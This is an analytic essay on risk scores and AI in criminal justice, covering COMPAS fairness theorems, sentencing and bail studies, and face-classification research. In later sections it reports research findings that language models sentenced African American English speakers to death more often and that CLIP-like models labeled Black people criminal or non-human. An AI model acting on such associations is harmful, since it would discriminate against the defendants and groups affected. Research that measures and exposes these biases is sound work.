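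Chouldechova proved that if a tool has the same predictive value in two groups with different base rates, it cannot also have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate in both, unless it never wrongly flags anyone.

The formula doesn't determine how large the gap must be or which error rate it must affect. A developer could equalize the false positive rates and let the false negative rates differ more. But Chouldechova showed that in Broward County, with the predictive value held at the white defendants' 59%, this would raise the false negative rate for Black defendants from 28% to about 70%. COMPAS would then miss most of the Black defendants who were later arrested again.

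The alternative is to give up equal predictive value, for example by setting a different threshold for each race. Small differences in predictive value would allow a wide range of error rates, which reduces the loss of accuracy. But a court might then release a Black defendant who scored 6 and detain a white defendant with the same score, and many people would call that discrimination.

### The general result

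Kleinberg and two colleagues proved a related result about the scores themselves, which holds wherever anyone sets the threshold. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, treated each score as a probability and considered three conditions:

- Calibration within each group: of the people who score 0.3, for example, 30% reoffend in either group.
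- Balance for the positive class: people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

The last two conditions extend equal false negative and false positive rates to scores without a threshold. The theorem is that scores can meet all three conditions only if the two groups have equal base rates or the scores predict perfectly.

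The reason is that calibrated scores must add up to the number of people who reoffend. Ten people who score 0.3 add 3 to the total, and three of them reoffend. Let *x* be the average score of the people who reoffend and *y* the average score of those who do not. In a group with base rate *p*, the average score is then

*p* = *px* + (1 − *p*)*y*

which rearranges to

*p* / (1 − *p*) = *y* / (1 − *x*)

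If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, the right-hand side is the same, so the base rates must be equal. The only exception is when *x* is 1 and *y* is 0, which makes the right-hand side 0/0. In that case everyone who reoffends has a score of 1 and everyone else has 0, so the prediction is perfect.

Neither exception helps much in practice. Nobody can predict crime perfectly, and the base rates in Broward County were 13 percentage points apart after Barenstein's correction. Even when the base rates are equal, a score can satisfy all three conditions and still be useless, for example if it is the same for everyone. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that scores can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions nearly perfect.

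The theorem applies to any risk estimates, including those a judge makes privately. Replacing COMPAS with human judgment would therefore not remove the conflict, but would make it harder to measure.

Unequal false positive rates can still be harmful, depending on how the score is used. Chouldechova worked out their effect under a simple policy in which a higher-risk score brings a longer penalty. Among people who do not reoffend, the difference between the groups' average penalties equals the extra penalty multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If a higher-risk score added 12 months in custody, Black defendants in Broward County who would not reoffend would spend, on average, about 2.6 months longer in custody than their white counterparts. If the score brought drug treatment instead, the same error rates could favor Black defendants.

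When a high-risk score leads to detention, it is hard to tell innocent people that their group's higher rate of wrongful detention is acceptable because the score is calibrated. But equalizing the rates would mean detaining more low-risk white people or releasing more high-risk Black people. If those released committed crimes, many of their victims might also be Black.

### Arrests as a measure of crime

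Both ProPublica and Northpointe measured reoffending by arrests, which can differ widely from the number of crimes committed. According to FBI figures that Chouldechova cites, police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. Some of the people ProPublica counted as false positives had probably committed a crime without being caught.

If police caught the same share of offenders in each group, the missed offenders would make the figures less accurate but would not necessarily favor either group. The problem is more serious if police catch a larger share of offenders of one race. Flores and colleagues wrote that different rearrest rates describe "the behavior of defendants and the criminal justice system," not bias in the test. But if the justice system accounts for part of the difference, a test that predicts arrests equally well for both races may not predict crime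 equally well.

The earlier example, with recorded base rates of 50% and 40%, shows how much this could matter. Suppose that 62.5% of each group really reoffends, and that police catch 80% of the offenders in the first group and 64% in the second. Suppose also that an offender's score does not affect the chance of arrest.

| | First group, recorded | First group, actual | Second group, recorded | Second group, actual |
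|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 62.5% | 40% | 62.5% |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 75% | 60% | 94% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 33% | 27% | 7% |
| False negative rate | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

In this example, Northpointe's defense would fail, because the base rates would be equal and could not justify the difference in false positive rates. A flag would also be much less reliable for the more heavily policed group, although the arrest records would show no difference. A figure like ProPublica's would also be wrong, because it would understate the disparity. The recorded false positive rate is 1.5 times as high in the first group, while the actual rate is five times as high.

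These numbers are invented, and the bias could run the other way. If police solved a smaller share of crimes by Black offenders, the records would exaggerate how badly COMPAS treats Black defendants. The Broward County data cannot settle this because they omit crimes that led to no arrest.

Arrests for violence may be a better measure of reoffending than arrests for minor offenses, since they probably depend more on reports from victims and less on where police patrol. Flores and colleagues found a racial gap in these arrests too, with 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants rearrested for a violent offense. That makes it less likely that policing of minor offenses explains the whole difference in base rates, but arrests for violence are also an incomplete measure because police fail to solve more than half of violent crimes.

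A further complication is that judges may detain people with high scores for longer. Barenstein cites research by the economist Bo Cowgill suggesting that longer detention itself affects whether people reoffend.

### Predictions by people with no training

Two years after ProPublica's investigation, *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) questioned whether COMPAS predicted rearrest any better than ordinary people. The researchers, at Dartmouth College, recruited 400 people online and gave each of them short descriptions of 50 real defendants from Broward County. The descriptions included the defendant's age, sex, current charge and number of earlier adult and juvenile offenses. Participants guessed whether each defendant would be arrested again within two years, and were right 62% of the time on average, compared with 65% for COMPAS.

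The participants' predictions were also no fairer than those of COMPAS. The basic descriptions left out race, so their unequal errors came from facts such as age and criminal record. This fits the mathematical results, which apply to people as well as software.

Dressel and Farid then built a simple formula that used only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions. It was nearly as accurate as COMPAS, so the long questionnaire and secret calculation probably added little to the prediction of rearrest in Broward County.

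The developer, equivant, called the comparison misleading in its *Official Response to Science Advances*. It said that most of the 137 questions measure a person's needs, such as treatment, and are not used to calculate the risk score. It also criticized the study for not testing its results on an independent sample. The point about the questions corrects an error in the study's description of COMPAS, but it does not make the score more accurate. It also shows a drawback of secrecy, since outsiders could not check which answers the score used.

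Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, several of whom worked for the federal courts, also published a rejoinder defending risk tools. The most informative reply was a new set of experiments by Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), reported in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*. They suspected that the original study had made the task too easy. Its descriptions of defendants contained only a few facts, nearly all of them useful. Participants also learned after each guess whether they had been right, whereas a judge may never find out. And about half of the defendants had been rearrested, so a participant who expected a new arrest half the time would be close to the actual rate.

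Lin and colleagues used the same kind of descriptions and feedback and got nearly the same result, with people right 64% of the time and COMPAS 65%. They then asked participants to predict new arrests for violent crime. Only 11% of the defendants in the sample had one. COMPAS was right 89% of the time, participants who received feedback 83%, and participants without feedback 60%. People greatly overestimated the risk even though the researchers had repeatedly told them how rare such arrests were.

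Somebody who predicted that no defendant would commit a violent crime would have matched the 89% accuracy, so Lin and colleagues also compared how well people and software ranked defendants by risk. In one test they used another tool, the LSI-R, and gave participants ten more facts about each defendant, on subjects such as work and drug use. The half of the defendants whom participants considered riskiest included 58% of those who reoffended, barely better than chance. The figure was 74% for the LSI-R and 80% for a statistical model the researchers built.

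These experiments are good evidence that software can beat untrained people when the task involves weighing a lot of information or when the outcome is rare. They are weaker evidence about judges, who have experience and see the defendant in person. Scientific American reported that researchers from the earlier study contested the new results.

The experiments also support one of the original criticisms of COMPAS. Lin and colleagues built a standard statistical model that used only the facts in the short descriptions, and it was right 68% of the time, three percentage points better than COMPAS. A court that wants statistical predictions could therefore use a short public formula that defendants can check. The formula would still be subject to the conflict between calibration and equal error rates, and it would still predict arrests rather than crimes.

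### COMPAS in 2025 and 2026

A decade after ProPublica's investigation, COMPAS is still a leading example of a risk tool. In August 2025, *Algorithmic fairness*, an article about regulation, described it as one of the more prominent tools for judges and parole boards, and the most criticized. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, the 2026 paper on predicting violence, again used the Broward County data. The defendants in that data were assessed in 2013 and 2014, so the results are weak evidence of how accurate COMPAS is today or in other places.

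Writers also still overstate what the investigation found. *Algorithmic fairness* says that, because of the unequal errors, more white than Black recidivists received lighter sentences or parole. ProPublica's error rates cannot show this, because they are based on pretrial scores and later arrests, not on what judges or parole boards decided.

Public agencies are adopting newer tools. Cartwright (2026) reported in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* that Michigan planned to start testing a system for classifying prisoners on December 1, 2026, with technology from the nonprofit Recidiviz. The classifications affect how freely prisoners can move and which activities they can join. Officials expect the new system to predict violence about 30% more accurately than the current one, but their announcement did not explain how they calculated that figure.

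## Risk scores and language models in sentencing

Judges may see a risk score when they set bail and when they sentence, and prison officials use scores to decide who can leave early. A biased score harms a defendant only if it changes one of these decisions. Studies of real courts have found that judges often depart from the scores, and that these departures can widen racial gaps more than the scores alone would have. In a 2024 experiment, language models chose the death penalty more often for hypothetical defendants who used African American English.

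### State v. Loomis

The best-known US ruling on risk scores at sentencing is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to the lesser charges of trying to flee an officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. A COMPAS report in his presentence file rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The file included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long.

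The prosecutor cited the scores anyway, and the trial judge mentioned them, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, when ruling out probation. Loomis received consecutive sentences of four and seven years, with six years in confinement and five under supervision.

Loomis argued that using COMPAS violated his right to due process for three reasons. He could not check the score's accuracy because Northpointe kept the calculation secret, the score described a group of people like him although he was entitled to an individual sentence, and it took gender into account. He did not bring an equal protection claim or appeal on the ground of racial bias.

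The court rejected all three arguments. It said Loomis could check the answers that went into the score, such as his 12 earlier arrests, and could argue that the result was wrong. It found a score based on group data acceptable as long as it was only one of several factors. It accepted the use of gender because men reoffend more often than women, so leaving gender out would make the scores less accurate for both.

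But it limited how judges may use COMPAS. They may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision. They must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Every presentence report that includes a COMPAS score must warn the judge that:

- the developer has not disclosed how it weighs the factors;
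- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals;
- some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk;
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin;
- its developers intended it for corrections staff, not for sentencing.

These limits are hard to enforce. The court allowed judges to use a low score to divert an offender from prison, but an offender denied diversion because of a high score may go to prison instead. The warning about race includes no estimate of how large the problem is, so it is little help to a judge deciding how far to discount a score of 8.

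The case also cannot show whether COMPAS made Loomis's sentence longer. The trial judge later said the sentence would have been the same without it. Researchers have to compare many defendants to learn whether scores change sentences.

### Sentencing in Virginia

In July 2002, Virginia began using a risk score statewide for people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offenses. The state wanted to free prison beds by diverting the lowest-risk 25% of these offenders to probation or a shorter jail term. The score added up points for factors such as age, criminal record, employment and marital status. If a defendant scored below the threshold, a checked box on the front of the sentencing worksheet recommended an alternative punishment, but judges could ignore the recommendation.

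In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared defendants whose risk scores were just below the cutoff for recommending diversion with otherwise very similar defendants just above it. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The recommendation therefore affected sentencing, but judges followed it in only 44% of the cases in which it called for diversion.

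Among defendants with the same recommended prison sentence under the state's guidelines, white defendants were 11 percentage points more likely than Black defendants to be rated low risk. Race was not an input to the risk score. Earlier incarceration contributed most to the racial gap in scores, followed by employment, gender and marital status.

Stevenson and Doleac estimated the score's effect on racial disparities in sentencing by comparing the two years before it was introduced with the two years after. They used defendants who were not eligible for a score to account for other changes in sentencing. The gap between Black and white defendants did not change significantly statewide, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a 12% increase in Black defendants' sentences relative to white defendants'. The result was still not significant when they used other time periods and comparison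 groups (Stevenson and Doleac, *Online Appendix*, 2023).

The gap did widen in the half of courts where the score seemed to influence judges most. Relative to white defendants, Black defendants in those courts became about 4 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences lengthened by about 17%. The increase in incarceration was only weakly statistically significant, and the analysis was exploratory.

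Both the risk score and the judges contributed to the racial gap in sentences. Black defendants had higher scores, and they received harsher sentences than white defendants with the same score. According to an estimate in the appendix, Black defendants' sentences were about one eighth longer even after adjusting for the risk score, the guidelines and the judge. The remaining gap could reflect bias, although the records omit some facts a judge would know. Prosecutors probably contributed too, because most cases ended in guilty pleas and many plea agreements specified the sentence.

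Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the score. The table gives their 2019 estimates of how the score changed each group's chance of incarceration relative to white or older defendants.

| | What judges did | Full compliance with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | No significant change | Up 3.7 percentage points |
| Defendants under 23 | Up 4 percentage points | Up 15 percentage points |

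The increase for Black defendants disappears if "following the score" means giving low-risk defendants who face prison a short jail term instead of no time at all. The result for age is more robust. Being under 30 added 13 points to the score, more than the 9 points for five or more earlier incarcerations, but judges were often lenient with young people because they considered them less culpable.

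In the final version of their paper (2024), Stevenson and Doleac also report no detectable improvement in public safety or reduction in incarceration, which were the score's other aims. One reason is that the score was a weak predictor. Given one defendant who was later convicted of a new felony and one who was not, it ranked the first as riskier only about 58% of the time. A more complex model with many more inputs reached 59%. Virginia later removed the social and economic factors from the score, but Stevenson and Doleac found no change in racial disparities afterward.

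### Bail in Kentucky

Bail is a different decision from sentencing, because the defendant has not been convicted and the judge is mainly supposed to consider whether they will return to court and stay out of trouble. In Kentucky in 2011, pretrial staff scored defendants from 0 to 24. An unresolved earlier case added seven points, for example, and a prior felony conviction added one. Judges learned only whether the person was low risk (0 to 5), moderate risk (6 to 13) or high risk (14 or more), as McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?*

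*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses a change in bail law to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a prediction. Before the law, about 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges released only 32% of those defendants without requiring money bail. In June 2011, the new law recommended that judges not require money bail in low- and moderate-risk cases, while the risk scores stayed the same.

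Release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points for low- and moderate-risk defendants, but did not rise for high-risk defendants. Some of the increase may have come from judges who had ignored risk levels until the law required them to consider them. After accounting for this, Albright estimated that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30–40% for defendants near the threshold. The recommendation probably protected judges from blame, since they could point to the legislature's advice if a released defendant committed a crime.

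The new policy benefited Black defendants less than white defendants, raising the rate of release without money bail by 9.4 percentage points for Black defendants and 17.5 points for white defendants. Before the law, low- and moderate-risk defendants of both races had received similar treatment. Afterward, white defendants in this group were about 10 points more likely than Black defendants to avoid money bail.

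This gap came mostly from judges' departures from the recommendation. If judges had always followed it, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail, because more of them were rated high risk. The actual difference was 9.3 points. There is little evidence that individual judges applied the recommendation differently by race. Judges in places with more Black defendants responded less to it, whatever the defendant's race, and adjusting for this removed about three quarters of the racial difference in its effect. It is unclear from the data why those judges responded less.

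### Randomized trials of a pretrial score

A randomized trial can avoid many of the difficulties of before-and-after comparisons. The Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, uses nine factors to predict misconduct before trial. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the judge saw the PSA in some cases and not in others, effectively at random. Imai and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, analyzed nearly 1,900 of these cases and found that seeing the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did after release.

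The risk score had little effect on racial differences. It may have widened the gap between men and women, because it seemed to make decisions harsher for men rated as risky and more lenient for women. The data were preliminary and came from one county, so a small racial effect could have gone unnoticed.

A later analysis of the trial, *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* by Ben-Michael, Imai and others, found that the PSA did not make the judge's cash bail decisions more accurate, and that following the score automatically would have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge. An early version of the paper also found that the PSA's recommendations would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often on nonwhite defendants than on white ones. The judge's freedom to disagree with the PSA probably spared some defendants unnecessary cash bail.

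*Triage Score* (2026) extends the same researchers' approach to Utah, using a randomized trial to compare judges alone, judges with the PSA and the PSA alone. The data include all the information that judges had when they made each decision, which makes it easier to separate the effect of the score from the effect of other facts in the file.

### Early release from federal prison

Discretion matters less in federal prisons, where a risk category has direct legal consequences. Under the First Step Act of 2018, prisoners can earn time credits by taking part in programs and work, but generally only those rated minimum or low risk can use the credits to move to home confinement or supervised release sooner. The Justice Department created a tool called PATTERN to assign the categories. It has separate scales for men and women, and separate scales for the risk of any new offense and the risk of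 a violent one.

In January 2020, before fully putting PATTERN into use, the department dropped two factors that critics had associated with racial disparities: a prisoner's age at first arrest or conviction, and whether the prisoner had surrendered voluntarily to begin the sentence.

In a December 2021 review, the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research arm, found that PATTERN predicted recidivism fairly well overall but overpredicted general recidivism for many Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners compared with white prisoners. It also underpredicted violent recidivism for some prisoners of color. These errors can keep someone in prison longer because their risk was overpredicted, or lead to the release of someone whose risk is higher than their category suggests.

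The department corrected scoring errors and adjusted the thresholds between risk categories so that more prisoners would qualify as minimum or low risk. This helps people whose risk the tool had overestimated, including many Black prisoners, but a given score still does not indicate the same risk for every race. A prisoner whose score is a few points too high because of that difference can still be placed in too high a risk category.

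### Are judges fairer without a score?

Supporters of risk scores argue that the alternative is worse because judges are also biased and inconsistent. There is good evidence that judges' decisions are unequal. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull studied bail in New York City, where judges are assigned almost at random. To account for racial differences in risk, they estimated how defendants would behave if everyone were released, based partly on what happened after releases by the more lenient judges. They concluded that two thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants came from judges treating people with the same risk differently. They found evidence of both racial bias and statistical discrimination, in which a judge uses race as a clue to risk.

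This is a strong argument against assuming that a court without scores is fair. But adding a score may not fix the problem, because the same judges decide how to use it. In Kentucky, judges given a uniform recommendation produced a larger racial gap than they would have by following it. In Virginia, Black defendants received harsher sentences than white defendants with the same score.

Making the score binding would remove that discretion, but its effect on racial gaps would vary. It would have narrowed the gap in Kentucky after the 2011 law and might have widened it in Virginia, where it would also have sent many more young people to prison. A judge who releases a high-risk 19-year-old may know the risk and still think that prison is the wrong punishment. Predictions that scores would greatly reduce both crime and incarceration often depend on the assumption that judges who release high-risk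 defendants have misjudged the risk.

The defense is therefore most convincing for decisions mainly about risk, such as bail, when a simple public score comes with a clear recommendation to release low-risk people. It is weaker for sentencing, which must also consider blame. Even for bail, a court that adopts a score should then check what happens to each group, because no one can tell from the score's accuracy how judges will respond to it.

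### The dialect experiment

Language models could bring a different kind of bias into court, because they respond to how a person writes as well as to facts about them. *AI Generates Covertly Racist Decisions about People Based on Their Dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) tested this by adapting matched guise, a method from linguistics in which listeners judge speakers who say the same thing in different dialects or languages. The study gave language models short texts in African American English, a dialect associated with Black Americans, and in Standard American English, none of which mentioned race. Some pairs had the same meaning and differed only in dialect, such as "I be so happy" and "I am so happy."

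In one test, the models had to acquit or convict a defendant in a hypothetical trial. The only evidence was a text the defendant had written, which had nothing to do with a crime. In another test, the defendant had committed first-degree murder, and the models had to choose between life in prison and death.

| | African American English | Standard American English |
|---|---|---|
| Convicted | 68.7% | 62.1% |
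| Sentenced to death | 27.7% | 22.8% |

The models chose the death sentence roughly a fifth more often for users of African American English, a gap of about 5 percentage points. They also associated the dialect with negative stereotypes and less prestigious jobs. A general bias against nonstandard English did not fully explain the results, since the stereotypes were weaker for Appalachian English.

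Developers often train models with human feedback to stop them from making racist statements. In this study, that training reduced negative statements about Black people but did not remove the prejudice against their dialect. A company that tested its model only with direct questions about Black people could therefore wrongly conclude that it had removed the prejudice.

The experiment is good evidence that dialect alone can influence a model, but it is a poor simulation of a trial. No court would convict someone because of an unrelated social media post, and the models had to choose without any relevant evidence. Dialect might matter less with a real case file, or it might matter more if the file contained many pages of the defendant's speech. The models were GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several years old, so the percentages are not reliable estimates for current systems.

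### Newer models and real courts

Researchers have mostly tested newer models for other things. Ben-Michael and colleagues also had a language model make the bail decisions in the Dane County cases, and it was less accurate than the judge. This test was more realistic than the dialect experiment because it used real defendants and outcomes. But the model worked from structured facts about each case, so the test could not show whether a defendant's way of speaking would have affected its decisions.

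In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that earlier researchers had given to US federal judges. Versions of the case differed in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether precedent favored the appeal. GPT-4o's decisions followed precedent and depended little on sympathy for the defendant, which had swayed the human judges. A model might therefore be more consistent than a judge, but the study concerned an appeal rather than a sentence and did not vary the defendant's dialect.

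Judges have already consulted language models in cases. In March 2023, Anoop Chitkara, a judge of the Punjab and Haryana High Court in India, asked ChatGPT about the law on bail when attackers have acted with cruelty. Chitkara quoted the answer in an order denying bail to a man accused of a fatal assault, but wrote that it was only meant to give a broader picture and was not an opinion on the merits. The question included nothing the defendant had written. Dialect bias would be a greater risk if a court asked a model to summarize a defendant's letter pleading for leniency, or to judge from an interview transcript whether the defendant felt remorse.

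## Software that labels faces as criminal

A few researchers have trained software to tell criminals from other people by their faces, and have reported accuracies of up to 97%. The software had most likely learned to tell one collection of photographs from another. General image models, which can match a picture with any phrase, have matched crime words with some groups' faces more often than with others', though so far only in tests. Nobody has documented a case in which police, a shop or an employer acted against someone because software had labeled the person's face criminal.

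### Wu and Zhang's photographs

The nineteenth-century criminologist Cesare Lombroso claimed that criminals were born criminal and could be identified by their features. Later scientists discredited the idea, but in November 2016 the computer scientists Wu and Zhang revived it with machine learning in *Automated Inference on Criminality Using Face Images*. They later reissued the paper with a reply to their critics, *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*.

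"Automated Inference on Criminality Using Face Images", a 2016 paper by Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, tested whether software could tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. Wu and Zhang used ID photos of 1,856 Chinese men aged 18 to 55, none with facial hair or scars. The photos of 1,126 "non-criminals" came from the internet. The 730 "criminals" were 330 wanted suspects, whose pictures the authorities had published, and 400 men whose photos came from a city police department. (The paper's breakdown by type of crime adds up to 771.) The best of the four classifiers, a neural network, correctly labeled 89.5% of the men in photos kept out of its training. Labeling every man a non-criminal would have been correct 61% of the time.

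On average, the men in the criminal group had a more curved upper lip, slightly closer eyes and a 20% smaller angle between the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. Critics objected that the software might only be detecting smiles. Even a faint smile stretches the mouth, which widens that angle and flattens the lip. Most of the non-criminal photos came from the websites of organizations such as law firms and real estate companies, where people usually want to look friendly. The criminal photos were government ID portraits.

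Wu and Zhang replied that their Chinese students and colleagues saw no smiles, only faces that looked "somewhat more relaxed," which is still a difference in expression. They also admitted that they had not been able to control for social class, and guessed that doing so would lower the accuracy.

The researchers tried to rule out other explanations. When they assigned the labels at random, accuracy fell to 48%, so the software was not just memorizing faces. But it could still have been detecting differences between the sources of the photos, because random labels would not match those differences either. They also added visual noise to hide any traces of particular cameras, and the network was still right 77% of the time. Camera traces were therefore probably not the whole explanation, but the network could still have relied on smiles, which the noise would not hide.

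Wu and Zhang opposed any practical use of their software and showed why it would fail. They assumed that it flagged 89% of criminals and 7% of other men, and that 0.36% of the population were criminals. A flagged man would then have only a 4.4% chance of being a criminal.

### How a classifier can learn the source of a photo

A 2020 paper by Hashemi and Hall, since retracted, reported 97% accuracy in distinguishing 5,000 mugshots from 5,000 pictures taken from five other face collections. In *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*, Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020) listed other differences between the two sets. All the mugshots were scans of printed photos, made with the same camera model, and began as grayscale files in a format that loses no detail. The other pictures showed live people, came from various cameras and began as compressed color files. A neural network could reach a very high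 score using any of these differences.

Bowyer and colleagues then showed how easily this happens. They trained a simple classifier on mugshots and pictures from an ordinary face dataset, and it sorted new pictures from the same two sources with 95.9% accuracy. But it also labeled as criminal 63% of 689 portraits from a third dataset, of people who had probably never been convicted of anything.

They suggested that journals reject any study that takes the photos for each label from a different source. A more convincing experiment would use identical twins, only one of whom has a criminal record, or two similar-looking people cut from the same group photo. They cited a Cornell study that took all its photos from one source and found that people could pick out the criminals slightly better than chance. Its author thought people probably based many of their decisions on information other than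 the face, and warned against using the results in criminal justice.

### What a conviction records

Better photographs would not solve the labeling problem. Bowyer and colleagues imagine five pictures of one man: before he thinks of committing a crime, while he is planning one, after he has committed it, in prison, and after his release. A developer has to decide which of these faces to label "criminal," although neither planning a crime nor being convicted of one changes a face in any distinctive way. The label can also depend on local law, since using marijuana is a crime in some US states and not in others.

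A conviction also depends on police suspecting and arresting someone, prosecutors bringing charges, and a court finding the person guilty or accepting a plea. About 95% of US convictions follow a plea deal, and 15% of people later proved innocent had pleaded guilty. Bowyer and colleagues illustrated their article with the face of Thomas Doswell, who spent 19 years in prison for a crime he did not commit. A model trained on convictions during those years would have learned to classify his face as criminal.

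If police or jurors find certain faces suspicious, software could predict convictions from faces without learning anything about who commits crimes. Testing COMPAS against rearrest raises a similar problem. Wu and Zhang conceded that taking convictions as the truth had been "a serious oversight." Their data also included wanted suspects, who may not have been convicted, and a US mugshot shows only that police arrested someone.

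### The Harrisburg paper

In 2020, Harrisburg University in Pennsylvania announced that its researchers had developed software that could predict from a facial photograph whether someone was a criminal. It put the accuracy at 80% and claimed that the software had "no racial bias." The university said the software was meant to help police prevent crime. The academic publisher Springer Nature was reportedly planning to include the researchers' paper in a book.

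An open letter against publication was signed by 1,700 academics, according to MyJoyOnline's *Facial recognition to predict criminals sparks row over AI bias*. They argued that no system could predict criminality without racial bias, because the legal system treats people of color more harshly at every stage, which distorts the data (quoted in VentureBeat's *Letter decrying predictive criminality AI research paper passes 1000 signatures*). Springer Nature then confirmed that it would not publish the paper (summarized in Genetic Literacy Project's *Race science?*), and the university removed its announcement at the researchers' request.

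Without a published paper, outsiders could not check either the 80% figure or the claim of "no racial bias."

### How CLIP chooses a label

General image models do not need examples of criminals. OpenAI's CLIP learned from 400 million images and the text that accompanied them, and a user can ask it to sort pictures into any categories that can be put into words. It scores a picture in four steps:

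1. One part of the model converts the picture into a list of numbers, and another part does the same for each phrase, such as "a photo of a criminal."
2. The software measures how similar the picture's list is to each phrase's list.
3. It multiplies each similarity by a scale factor, usually 100, and applies a function called softmax, which turns the results into shares that add up to 100%.
4. The phrase with the largest share becomes the label.

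Suppose a face has a similarity of 0.26 to "criminal" and 0.25 to "person." Multiplying by 100 gives 26 and 25. The share for "criminal" is

*e*^26 / (*e*^26 + *e*^25) = *e* / (*e* + 1) ≈ 73%

which leaves 27% for "person." A tiny difference in similarity has become what looks like a confident answer.

The 73% reflects only how the phrases on the list compare with each other, not the chance that the person is a criminal. Similarities of 0.06 and 0.05 would give the same shares, even though neither phrase would fit the picture well. Adding a phrase also changes the shares. If "child" is added with a similarity of 0.27, it gets 67%, and "criminal" falls to 24%.

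### OpenAI's own test

OpenAI tested CLIP this way in the paper that introduced it, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP labeled 10,000 faces from FairFace, choosing from 14 combinations of race and gender, three crime labels ("thief," "criminal" and "suspicious person") and four non-human labels, such as "animal" and "gorilla."

| Race in FairFace | Given a crime label | Given a non-human label |
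|---|---|---|
| White | 24.9% | 5.5% |
| Indian | 24.4% | 7.6% |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7% | 2.0% |
| Black | 16.4% | 14.4% |
| Latino | 10.8% | 3.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| East Asian | 1.3% | 0.0% |

CLIP gave crime labels to 16.5% of men and 9.8% of women. It gave them to about 18% of people under 20, compared with 12% of those aged 20 to 60. Black people were less likely than white people to get a crime label, but by far the most likely to get a non-human one.

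The list of labels may explain part of the racial pattern. If captions on the internet mention race more often when the person is not white, a label for Black men would match their pictures strongly and leave a smaller share for "criminal." OpenAI did not test this, but it found that adding "child" to the list cut the share of children aged 3 to 9 whom CLIP gave a crime or non-human label from 35% to 4.3%. *Evaluating CLIP* (2021), by Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, also mostly from OpenAI, warned that the choice of labels matters especially for a model like CLIP because any developer can invent categories for it.

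### Larger training sets

Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, tested 14 free models built like CLIP. Some were trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned images from the web, and others on a version with 2 billion. The test pictures showed 597 people who had stated their own race. All had neutral expressions and wore identical gray T-shirts. The models chose from OpenAI's seven crime and non-human labels and one neutral label, "human being." The table shows how often two of the model designs chose "criminal."

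| | Large model, 400 million images | Large model, 2 billion | Smaller model, 400 million | Smaller model, 2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 12.4% | 77.4% | 99.5% | 79.6% |
| Latino men | 1.9% | 71.2% | 98.1% | 51.0% |
| White men | 8.1% | 61.3% | 89.2% | 33.3% |
| Black women | 21.2% | 41.3% | 81.5% | 8.2% |
| White women | 2.2% | 23.3% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

With more training data, the large model's rate of labeling Black men as criminal rose by 65 percentage points, and its rate for Latino men rose by 69 points. The paper's abstract gives these increases as "65%" and "69%," which understates them, since the rate for Black men rose to about six times its earlier level. But the smaller model and a third design improved, so the study does not show that more data always makes the problem worse. Only one large design was available in both versions. The gap between Black and white men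 still grew in both models in the table, from 4 to 16 points in the large one and from 10 to 46 points in the smaller one.

The captions are a likely source of the association. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) found that the dataset disproportionately links men, and people who look Black or Middle Eastern, with crime-related text.

### Does the pattern persist, and does the list create it?

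Newer models give mixed results. In *When Pointing Becomes Profiling*, Azizi, Razmara and colleagues (2026) tested SteerViT, a model that highlights the part of a picture that a user names. They showed it four computer-generated people who were identical except for race. It highlighted the Black person 9.2 percentage points more often when given crime words than when given job titles, though the estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 1 to 17 points). On real photographs the difference was 2.6 points. In four other models, including Meta's SAM 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, the difference was at most one point in either direction.

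The strongest commercial models are harder to test because they often refuse to answer. *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that models including GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused earlier bias tests at high rates. A refusal protects the person in the picture, but it does not show whether the model still makes the association.

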